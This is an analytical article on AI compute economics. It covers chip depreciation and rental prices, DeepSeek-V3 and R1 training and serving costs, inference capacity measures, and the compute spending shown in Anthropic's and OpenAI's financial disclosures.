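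In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called the practice a common form of fraud. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 through 2028, inflating profits by 26.9 percent at Oracle and 20.8 percent at Meta. Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, reports his argument alongside a smaller estimate from *The Economist*, which found that annual pre-tax profits at five large companies would fall by $26 billion, or about 8 percent, if equipment were depreciated over three years. Burry's estimate averages about $59 billion a year, probably in part because it covers later years, when the companies will own far more equipment.

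Burry's strongest point is that companies lengthened these lives while Nvidia was speeding up its releases to about one new generation a year. "Fraud" is much harder to justify, since Meta disclosed both the change and its effect on earnings. But investors have trouble checking the estimates. Mint notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle do not list depreciation separately in their income statements, and new American rules that require more detail will not apply to most companies until 2028.

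Nvidia replied that a chip that no longer suits the largest training runs can serve models to users, and later do general scientific computing. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said A100s sold six years earlier were still fully used. Michael Intrator, chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, said a customer had rebooked a batch of H100s at 95 percent of the original price. Both companies depend on buyers and lenders believing that chips last.

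CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's technology policy center, says this could happen but that there are probably too few buyers for old chips, given how many new ones Nvidia sells. It adds that a data center short of electricity might do better to replace a working chip with one that earns more per kilowatt, so a chip's economic life could end before it physically fails.

### What old chips earned in 2026

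So far, rents have gone against Burry. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and by most counts its rent rose by between a third and a half in 2026:

- Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a rise of 35 percent from January to October, based on figures from Ornn Data that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published.
- IBTimes UK's *'Freefall'* reports 45 percent since December.
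- 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, a Taiwanese news report, cites Silicon Data for an increase from just under $2 an hour to almost $3 by August.

*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian account of the Ornn data, gives 54 percent instead. It also reports increases of 9 to 143 percent since January for the chips tracked, but Asianet Newsable gives the same range for how far rents were above a six-year straight-line path, so the Russian article probably mislabels the range.

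The sources disagree more about newer chips. For the B200, Silicon Data's prices rose roughly 10 to 20 percent by August, while Ornn's were up 120 percent in October. In Ornn's data, H100 rents fell in the first quarter before recovering, although SemiAnalysis found that one-year contract rates rose through March.

Resale prices for A100s and H100s were also well above what three- or five-year depreciation would imply, according to a September finding by Silicon Data cited in TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200*. CoreWeave has signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after the chip's debut, though it may have installed these particular chips later.

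Tom's Hardware explains why old chips can stay in use even when better ones exist. Many older data center halls supply about 20 kilowatts per rack and use air cooling. Nvidia's current racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, so they can't go into those halls without a rebuild. Even where new chips would fit, the financial case for replacement was modest at August's rental prices. An H100 rented at $3 an hour earned about $2.07 per kilowatt-hour, counting its share of the server's power. A B200 at $5.65 an hour earned about $2.70, assuming it draws as much power as a GB200, and that 30 percent gain would have to cover the cost of the new chip.

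All of this evidence comes from a period of shortage. Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, warned in October 2026 that rents would go into "freefall" if supply ever exceeded demand, as telecommunications prices did after companies laid too much fiber around 2000. Burry agreed. Once an owner has paid for a chip, running it for another hour costs little, so owners competing for customers could cut rents sharply and still keep their chips running. Chips bought in 2026 could therefore earn much less in their fourth year than those bought in 2022.

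Rajgopal (2026) adds in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that working chips don't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. A chip can indeed last six years without earning back its price. But when rents for three- and four-year-old chips are rising, a three-year life is hard to defend for those generations. If the A100s that trained GPT-4 are also still in use, the run's share of the cluster's cost was closer to $35 million than to $69 million, although nobody could have known that in 2022.

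## What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training cost includes and leaves out

Outsiders had to piece together GPT-4's price because OpenAI never published one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, did publish a price for its DeepSeek-V3 model in December 2024. It used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

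The H800 is a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. It matches the H100 in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic but has slower links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff, reports that training used 2,048 of these chips, which means the job took about 57 days. Pretraining used about 96 percent of the chip-hours. The rest went into preparing the model for longer inputs and fine-tuning it.

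The $2 rental price is an assumption. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), states that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, so it probably didn't rent these chips. The assumed price was reasonable for the time. Epoch AI used $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour to estimate OpenAI's costs for 2024, and that range would put DeepSeek-V3 at $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

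Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's disclosure that the $5.6 million figure covers only the official training. It excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which change or remove one part of a design to see how much it contributes. Because the figure counts only chip rent, it also excludes salaries and the cost of collecting data.

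The $5.6 million leaves out the work that came before the full training run, some of which is known. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek tested each new technique on small models, did a little tuning at large scale and then combined everything in a single full run. For example, it tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters and found that accuracy fell by less than 0.25 percent compared with 16-bit training. Patel and colleagues add that DeepSeek took several months to develop its memory-saving form of attention.

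### Do the operations match the chip-hours?

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a twelfth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B and a third of the EU's threshold. Pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours. At the H800's 16-bit peak, the chips would have performed:

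(2.66 × 10⁶ hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Utilization was therefore about 35 percent, the same as implied for Llama. But DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in 8 bits, and utilization was only about 17 percent of the 8-bit peak of 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* arrived at 23 percent because it assumed the slower PCIe version of the chip. Zhao and colleagues describe the SXM version, so 17 percent is the better figure. They also give 250 billion operations per training token, compared with 222 billion by the 6N rule. Attention probably accounts for the difference, and including it raises utilization to 39 percent of the 16-bit peak or 20 percent of the 8-bit peak.

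Epoch AI found no evidence for some commentators' suspicion that DeepSeek was hiding the true cost. It was more puzzled that the run had cost so much, which it attributes to the amount of data the chips had to exchange. In each of 58 layers, every token has to reach eight experts, most of them on other chips. Over the slower network between servers, just sending the tokens to their experts would take 11 days. With the return trips and the backward pass, communication could take longer than the entire run. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by sending data while the chips were calculating and by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers.

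Another reason for suspicion was that DeepSeek-V3 clearly outperformed Llama 3 70B, which had taken about twice as much compute. Epoch AI attributes this to a better design. Outsiders can count the parameters because DeepSeek released the model, but they can't verify the number of tokens, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). If the run had actually taken three times the reported chip-hours, utilization would have been under 12 percent of the 16-bit peak, surprisingly poor for engineers who put so much work into efficiency. The utilization check would not detect the problem if DeepSeek had understated both the tokens and the hours. Still, the reported 14.8 trillion tokens is in line with other models of the period, including Llama.

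*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) compares DeepSeek's figures with a general cost model. The model predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, both close to the reported figures. But it predicts a cost of $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, because it assumes a chip-hour costs about $1.16.

### The reaction in January 2025

Early readers compared DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B. Willison noted in *DeepSeek v3* that Meta had used 11 times as many chip-hours to train Llama. At $2 per chip-hour, Llama's training would have cost $62 million, compared with $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3. The comparison is fair because both figures cover a final training run and use the same price per chip-hour.

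After DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025, investors sold technology stocks, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent. A popular account was that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the billions were what companies spent in total, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei was a competitor arguing for tighter export controls, but he was right that the popular account compared the cost of one training run with companies' total spending.

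At the end of January, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. They called the $6 million figure "wrong," and TechSpot's headline, *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim*, presented the two sets of numbers as conflicting. Amodei, who put the cost of the chips at around $1 billion, cautioned that the report of 50,000 chips might not be true.

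The larger estimates, even if right, do not contradict DeepSeek's figure. Training V3 took 0.6 percent of the chip-hours that 50,000 chips provide in a year. If the $1.6 billion and the $944 million together cover four years and the chips are always busy, a chip-hour costs $1.45 and V3's share is $4.0 million. If the chips are busy 70 percent of the time, a chip-hour costs $2.07, almost exactly what DeepSeek assumed. Patel and colleagues mainly objected that readers had mistaken one part of the cost for the total cost, which DeepSeek had already warned against.

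### What R1 added

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1 in September 2025, when the journal Nature published the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks it down, again at $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a preliminary model trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
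| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 spent on training R1 comes on top of the cost of V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made clear, so the two together cost $5.87 million. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared only the $294,000 with Sam Altman's figure of more than $100 million for OpenAI. That comparison leaves out V3's cost, which is 95 percent of the cost of training R1 from scratch. DeepSeek also tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and did not include a price for that work.

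Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the January paper because publishing it would reveal how many chips the company really had. The figure DeepSeek later published was small, though DeepSeek is the only source for it.

Epoch AI had estimated that R1 cost about $1 million, more than three times too much. It based its calculation on 65,536 answers per training step, taking the figures of 1,024 questions and 64 answers to each from DeepSeek's earlier work. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a smaller version of the R1-Zero experiment that used 512 answers per step. If R1-Zero itself used 512, Epoch AI's estimates for that stage were 128 times too high for compute (6.1 × 10²³ FLOP) but only five times too high for cost (about $1 million). In that case, the chips would have run at little more than 1 percent of their 16-bit peak.

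### How much the final run leaves out

DeepSeek has not published its total research compute, but estimates exist for three other companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, compares spending on the final runs of released models with spending on all research compute. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their totals when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

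| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Source of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | Press reports of investor documents |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Stock listing documents |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Stock listing documents |

A company pays for a model's research before the model comes out, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with models released about a quarter later. They say the error bars on all three shares are wide.

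For OpenAI, both the total and the final-run cost are uncertain. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their last-quarter figures are projections. They show $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research cost was spread over "multiple years." Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it to $2 billion. If it was three years, training and research compute would total $6 billion, and the share for final runs would fall to about 8 percent. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference, so under the two-year assumption, final runs made up roughly 7 percent of its total compute spending.

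Most of OpenAI's final-run cost comes from GPT-4.5. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the rent gives about $390 million for that model, out of roughly $480 million for all the released models. The low end of all three ranges gives $130 million, and the high end gives $1.2 billion. With the other models unchanged, OpenAI's share could be from about 4 to 25 percent.

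For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu mostly started from estimates of each model's operations. They converted these to chip-hours by assuming 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining, and then to dollars at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Applying this method to DeepSeek-V3, with the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use for the H800, gives $2.6 million to $12 million. The middle of that range matches DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million. The match is partly luck, because the peak they use, 1,513 × 10¹² FLOP/s, is for the slower PCIe version, but it suggests that the assumptions are sensible. Reinforcement learning is harder to price. The article's main text gives a utilization of 5 to 20 percent, while its appendix gives 1 to 10 percent.

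MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. The upper figure is more than the $32 million that a 22.6 percent share implies for all of MiniMax's final runs. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That estimate is too low, because the $141 million total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its total covers only computing services bought from others and leaves out hardware it owns.

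The three estimates support the main conclusion that final training runs take a minority of research spending, but they are too uncertain to rank the companies.

If training V3 and R1 took between 10 and 23 percent of DeepSeek's research compute, their $5.87 million cost would imply a total of $26 million to $59 million. Renting 50,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost $876 million. So if DeepSeek and High-Flyer had that many chips, most were probably used for serving users, trading or other models, or had not yet arrived.

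### Shares of dollars and shares of operations

A final run that takes 10 percent of the money can take a larger share of the operations. Developers tune a final run carefully to keep the chips busy, while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Suppose the final run achieves 35 percent utilization and everything else 15 percent, on the same chips at the same price. The final run's share of operations is then:

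(10 × 35) ÷ (10 × 35 + 90 × 15) ≈ 21 percent

Reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect when it takes up many of the final run's chip-hours, as with Beam. So it would be a mistake to multiply a model's training FLOP by ten to estimate the operations in all the research behind it.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company at the frontier has to pay to test many ideas that don't work. A follower can read the leader's papers, study its models or train on their outputs. Knowing that something is possible also narrows the search. Denain and Wu therefore expect followers to spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs.

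MiniMax seems to fit this prediction. Anthropic has also accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's, so the data neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

The argument is still plausible. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so a competent team could now skip many of the experiments that produced them. One-year H100 contracts cost $2.35 per chip-hour in March 2026, and at that rate the same number of chip-hours as in the $5.6 million figure would cost $6.6 million. That is a fair estimate of what a team that already has the data, code and skill would spend on computing to repeat the run, but a team that had to discover the methods itself would spend far more.

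The cost of a final run is useful for comparing two models' training efficiency, as with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. It can't show how much a company spent to develop a model or how much a new competitor would need to spend.

Investors in January 2025 also could not infer from the $5.6 million figure how many chips the industry would buy. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that developers would use any savings to train better models for the same money or more. Chip sales have so far supported his argument, growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 when measured by computing power.

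## DeepSeek's serving costs: from operations per token to dollars

Training V3 and R1 was a one-time expense, but answering users' requests costs money every day. On March 1, 2025 the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) reported that DeepSeek had published figures for one day of serving both models. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, the source of those figures, covers 24 hours from noon on February 27 and includes all requests from the website, the app and the paid service for programmers:

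- Input: 608 billion tokens, of which 342 billion came from a cache of results saved from earlier requests.
- Output: 168 billion tokens.
- Hardware: an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 chips.
- Cost: $87,072, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

The cost is based on the hardware used, which comes to 43,536 chip-hours a day (226.75 servers × 8 chips × 24 hours). At that rate, 64 days of serving would use as many chip-hours as training V3 did. The service ran on at most 278 servers, or 2,224 chips. If DeepSeek and High-Flyer did have 50,000 chips, serving users took only a small share of them.

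### Counting the operations

Serving a token takes only a forward pass, or two operations per active parameter. Cached tokens skip this step, so the model had to process 266 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens, 434 billion in all:

2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (434 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²² FLOP

At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 1.55 × 10²³ FLOP that day, so utilization was about 21 percent. Utilization was only about 10 percent of the 8-bit peak, which is the right comparison for most of the multiplications here, as it was in training.

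Attention more than doubles the operations per output token. The average output token had 4,989 tokens before it, and with V3's dimensions, attention over that many tokens takes about 85 billion operations, compared with 74 billion for the parameters. If input tokens attended to as many tokens on average, the day's total would be about 5.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 34 percent of the 16-bit peak.

Attention takes so many operations partly because DeepSeek chose to save memory rather than operations. The model stores its intermediate results in compressed form and calculates directly with the compressed version. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that this roughly quadruples the arithmetic in attention compared with a standard design of the same shape. But the chips have far less data to move, so serving is cheaper despite the extra operations.

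An outsider who knew only the token counts could assume a utilization of 40 percent, as in training, and estimate that 3.2 × 10²² FLOP cost about $45,000, roughly half the actual figure. If they also ignored the cache and counted all 776 billion tokens, they would get about $81,000, which is nearly right only because the two mistakes cancel out.

### Dollars per million tokens

Dividing $87,072 by all 776 billion tokens gives 11 cents per million. That average is not very useful, because a cached input token takes much less computation than an output token. But the same servers and model handle both, so splitting the cost between them requires a rule.

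DeepSeek published enough data to split serving costs between input and output by machine time. A server processing prompts handled about 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, and a server generating replies produced about 14,800. At those speeds, the day's input would occupy 95.5 servers and the output 131.4. The total of 226.9 is almost exactly the reported average, so the figures are consistent with one another, though DeepSeek probably calculated the speeds from the same records.

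| Rule for dividing the cost | Per million input tokens | Per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every token costs the same | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| By operations, without attention | $0.09 | $0.20 |
| By machine time | $0.06 | $0.30 |
| In proportion to R1's list prices | $0.05 | $0.34 |
| Everything charged to output | $0 | $0.52 |

The input column averages over cached and new tokens. Each of the five rows adds up to the same $87,072. Machine time is the best basis for a cost estimate, because DeepSeek would have to rent more of it if users wrote longer prompts or wanted longer replies. The last row suits a company that charges only for answers.

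An outside test supports the speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running the model on 12 servers with eight H100s each, at 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per server. Its prompts were only 2,000 tokens long, which makes them easier to process than DeepSeek's live traffic. LMSYS puts the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens. A single server at that output speed costs the same amount per million tokens at $2 per chip-hour, so the figure evidently leaves out the servers that process the prompts. The comparable DeepSeek figure is therefore the $0.30 from machine time, not the $0.52.

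The rental price is also an assumption. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that owning and running an H100 cost $1.17 per hour in July 2026, at the prices large cloud companies pay. At that rate, DeepSeek's day of serving would cost about $51,000.

### The 545 percent margin

DeepSeek also calculated what it would have earned if it had charged R1's list prices for every token:

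- 342 billion cached input tokens at $0.14 per million: $48,000
- 266 billion new input tokens at $0.55 per million: $146,000
- 168 billion output tokens at $2.19 per million: $368,000

The total is about $562,000. Subtracting the cost leaves $475,000, which is 545 percent of the cost. Companies more often state profit as a share of revenue, which here is 85 percent.

DeepSeek called this revenue theoretical and said the real amount was substantially lower, because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. The account doesn't quantify the shortfall, but DeepSeek needed only 15.5 percent of the list-price total to cover the rent. If it had charged half of R1's prices for everything, the markup would still have been 223 percent. If it had also given away two thirds of the tokens, its revenue would have only slightly exceeded the rent.

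Idle hours matter less. DeepSeek moved servers to research and training when demand fell at night, and it counted only the servers in use toward the service's cost. A company with no other work for its chips would have to pay for the peak of 278 servers 24 hours a day. That would raise the daily cost to $107,000 and lower the list-price markup to 426 percent.

The cost also leaves out salaries and everything DeepSeek spent to develop the models. So 545 percent is a reasonable estimate of the markup over chip rent on an R1 token sold at full price, but not of DeepSeek's profit. The figure covers a single day in the weeks after R1 made the company famous, and that day may not have been typical.

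### Why reading and writing cost different amounts

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, because it already has the whole text. The chips read each parameter from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is the limit. The model has to generate a reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, so memory speed is usually the limit, as in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100.

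Excluding cached tokens, a DeepSeek server reading prompts processed about 32,200 tokens per second, 2.2 times as many as one writing replies. Counting the operations in attention would narrow the gap.

Epoch AI worked through a newer case, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. At 4 bits each, the model's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read in 0.87 milliseconds. If 100 users each send an 8,000-token prompt and get a 1,000-token reply, processing the prompts takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 1 millisecond of data movement. Generating the replies takes at most 50 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 920 milliseconds of data movement.

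Nearly all of the 920 milliseconds is spent reading the parameters 1,000 times, which takes as long for one user as for hundreds, so operators can share that time among many users by serving them together. They can also have the chips start on the next prompts while waiting for memory. The table applies both methods to Epoch AI's formulas and prices the rack at SemiAnalysis' ownership cost of $1.86 per chip-hour. The output price includes the cost of reading the prompts.

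| Users served at once | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | $32 |
| 100 | 109,000 | $0.34 |
| 869 | 667,000 | $0.06 |

The operations per token are the same in every row, but the cost differs by a factor of more than 500. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic becomes the limit and larger batches no longer lower the cost.

Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 benchmark runs and found that the chips reached about 65 percent of their stated arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of their stated memory speed. The memory figure also reflects the time chips spend communicating with each other, which the formulas leave out.

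Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that different tokens use different experts, so a large batch may require the chips to load close to all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters. The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token requires, while the total number determines how much memory the system needs and, for large batches, how much data it has to read. To generate replies, DeepSeek spread the experts over 18 servers, so each chip held only a few. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, which implies that about 12,700 conversations shared each group of 18 servers.

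Faster replies cost more because the system has to serve fewer users at once. Another technique, speculative decoding, partly offsets this extra cost. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The large model performs some operations on wrong guesses, so this is another case in which extra operations reduce the cost.

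### Caches and long conversations

Without its cache, DeepSeek would have had to process 776 billion tokens instead of 434 billion. If each server still processed uncached tokens at the same speed, DeepSeek would have needed about 350 servers instead of 227, and the day would have cost 54 percent more.

Caches matter far more for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and send the model the whole history at each step. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85 percent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, are cached prompts. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) recorded real programming sessions and replayed them on different chips. In their tests of the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median input was 88,000 tokens and the median output was 413. If 95 percent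 of such an input is cached, the model processes about 4,800 tokens, including the output. Counting the cached tokens too would overstate the parameter operations 18-fold.

A cached token still takes up memory, and the chips must read its stored results again for every new token of the reply. Batching doesn't help with this, since each conversation has its own history. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, a 262,000-token conversation takes up about 9 gigabytes. An H100's 80 gigabytes would hold eight such conversations, with no room left for the model.

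Long prompts are even more expensive when nothing is cached. Epoch AI estimated that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion output tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. A prompt 16 times as long makes each output token 40 times as expensive, because the chips have to process more prompt tokens and compute attention over more text for each token.

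The B200 and B300 are a useful comparison because they have the same 8-bit speed, but the B300 has 50 percent more memory. When Quilici and colleagues ran 384 agent sessions at once on a B300 server, 91 percent of the input was already in the chips' own memory. On a B200 server with only 196 sessions, the share was 73 percent, and the server had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory. The B300 costs more, however, and Quilici and colleagues found that the two chips performed about equally well per dollar.

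### Measuring capacity by agents

Several organizations have responded by measuring inference hardware in agents. Artificial Analysis introduced a benchmark in June 2026 that counts how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt of power while meeting speed targets. In October Epoch AI used the supply of high-bandwidth memory to estimate how many agents could run at once on all the chips shipped through 2027. Its estimate, summarized in *The finances of AI*, is 33 million to 171 million for frontier models, or billions for efficient open models. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the size and design of the leading models. Epoch AI also estimates that memory makes up 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024.

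Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, took a similar approach with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones.

Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about half of the total arithmetic speed but 73 percent of the capacity for agents. The index rates a GB300 at 8 times an H200, although its 8-bit arithmetic is about 2.5 times as fast.

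The 90 percent range for the growth, 4.2- to 5.1-fold, understates the uncertainty because it accounts for uncertainty in how many chips of each kind companies sold, but not in how well the chips perform. When Epoch AI checked the index against the AI model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. The growth estimate of 4.6-fold is too high if older chips come closer to their predicted output, but it is unaffected if they fall short by the same proportion.

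The choice of workload also matters. In May, Epoch AI estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year for both short and long prompts. The two rates are not directly comparable because the May figure was a longer-term trend. But the May calculation also assumed that the chips processed each prompt from scratch, which makes arithmetic more important.

Independent prices point the same way as the index. According to SemiAnalysis, serving DeepSeek-R1 at 54 tokens per second per user cost $0.59 per million tokens on an H100 and $0.082 on a GB200. A GB200 costs more per hour, so to reach that price it must have handled about 11 times as many tokens per chip. The comparison may overstate the GB200's advantage, since SemiAnalysis warns that its per-chip figures for some setups count only the chips that process prompts or only those that generate replies. Even so, the ratio would probably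 remain well above the 2.5 that 8-bit speeds suggest.

Estimates that use FLOP alone therefore can't simply apply a price per operation taken from training to inference. Comparisons between companies are also affected, because two developers with the same number of H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* could differ about threefold in how many agents they can serve if one had only H200s and the other only GB300s.

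No single correction factor would fix this, because the error changes direction between chip generations. From the H200 to the GB300, the increase in 8-bit speed understates the gain for agents by a factor of about three. From the GB300 to Nvidia's Rubin, it would overstate the gain, since 8-bit speed rises about 3.5-fold and the index only 2.2-fold. Epoch AI therefore expects capacity for agents to grow more slowly from here.

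## Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts compared with outside estimates

Anthropic had less freedom than DeepSeek to choose which costs to publish, because a company must file a prospectus with its financial results before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus for its stock market listing, became public on October 26, 2026. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results on November 2, and the shares began trading on November 19.

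OpenAI has not published a prospectus. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, says that OpenAI's audited results for 2025 came out in June 2026 through the journalist Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified them. Until then, outsiders had estimated Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending from press reports of confidential documents.

### What the companies spent

Anthropic reports compute and infrastructure as a single cost that covers all its uses of computing. The 2025 figure comes from Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), the half-year figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and the latest quarterly figure from The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

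| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.16 billion | $0.50 |
| All of 2025 | $7.33 billion | $4.6 billion | $0.63 |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $16.3 billion | $1.82 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic spent more on compute in three months of 2026 than in the previous six months. Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's 2023 total at $433 million in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

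The bill grew faster than the amount of computing that quarter. About $5 billion of the $9.9 billion went on capacity that Anthropic secured at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company blamed this purchase for most of its return to an operating loss.

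OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion in 2025, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

Both companies' net losses are far larger than their compute bills and are poor guides to compute spending. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than five times its compute bill. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of that to changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. The operating loss for the same period was $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.24 billion, so operating expenses were $34.5 billion, of which compute was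 $18.8 billion.

### Which line holds which computing

An income statement sorts costs by purpose, so Anthropic's compute is spread over three lines. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) describes what each contains:

| Line in the accounts | Computing it includes | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | Serving paying customers | Other costs of delivering the service |
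| Research and development | Training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude | Researchers' pay |
| Sales and marketing | Free access to Claude | Resellers' fees, advertising |

Counting free access as a sales and marketing cost is partly an inference. Hindustan Times gives sales, marketing and partnership costs of $3.2 billion for the first half of 2026, up 27-fold from $120 million a year earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that the whole sales and marketing line rose only 16-fold. Adding its estimates for free access ($640 million and $119 million) to the Hindustan Times figures gives almost exactly a 16-fold rise, so the line evidently includes free access.

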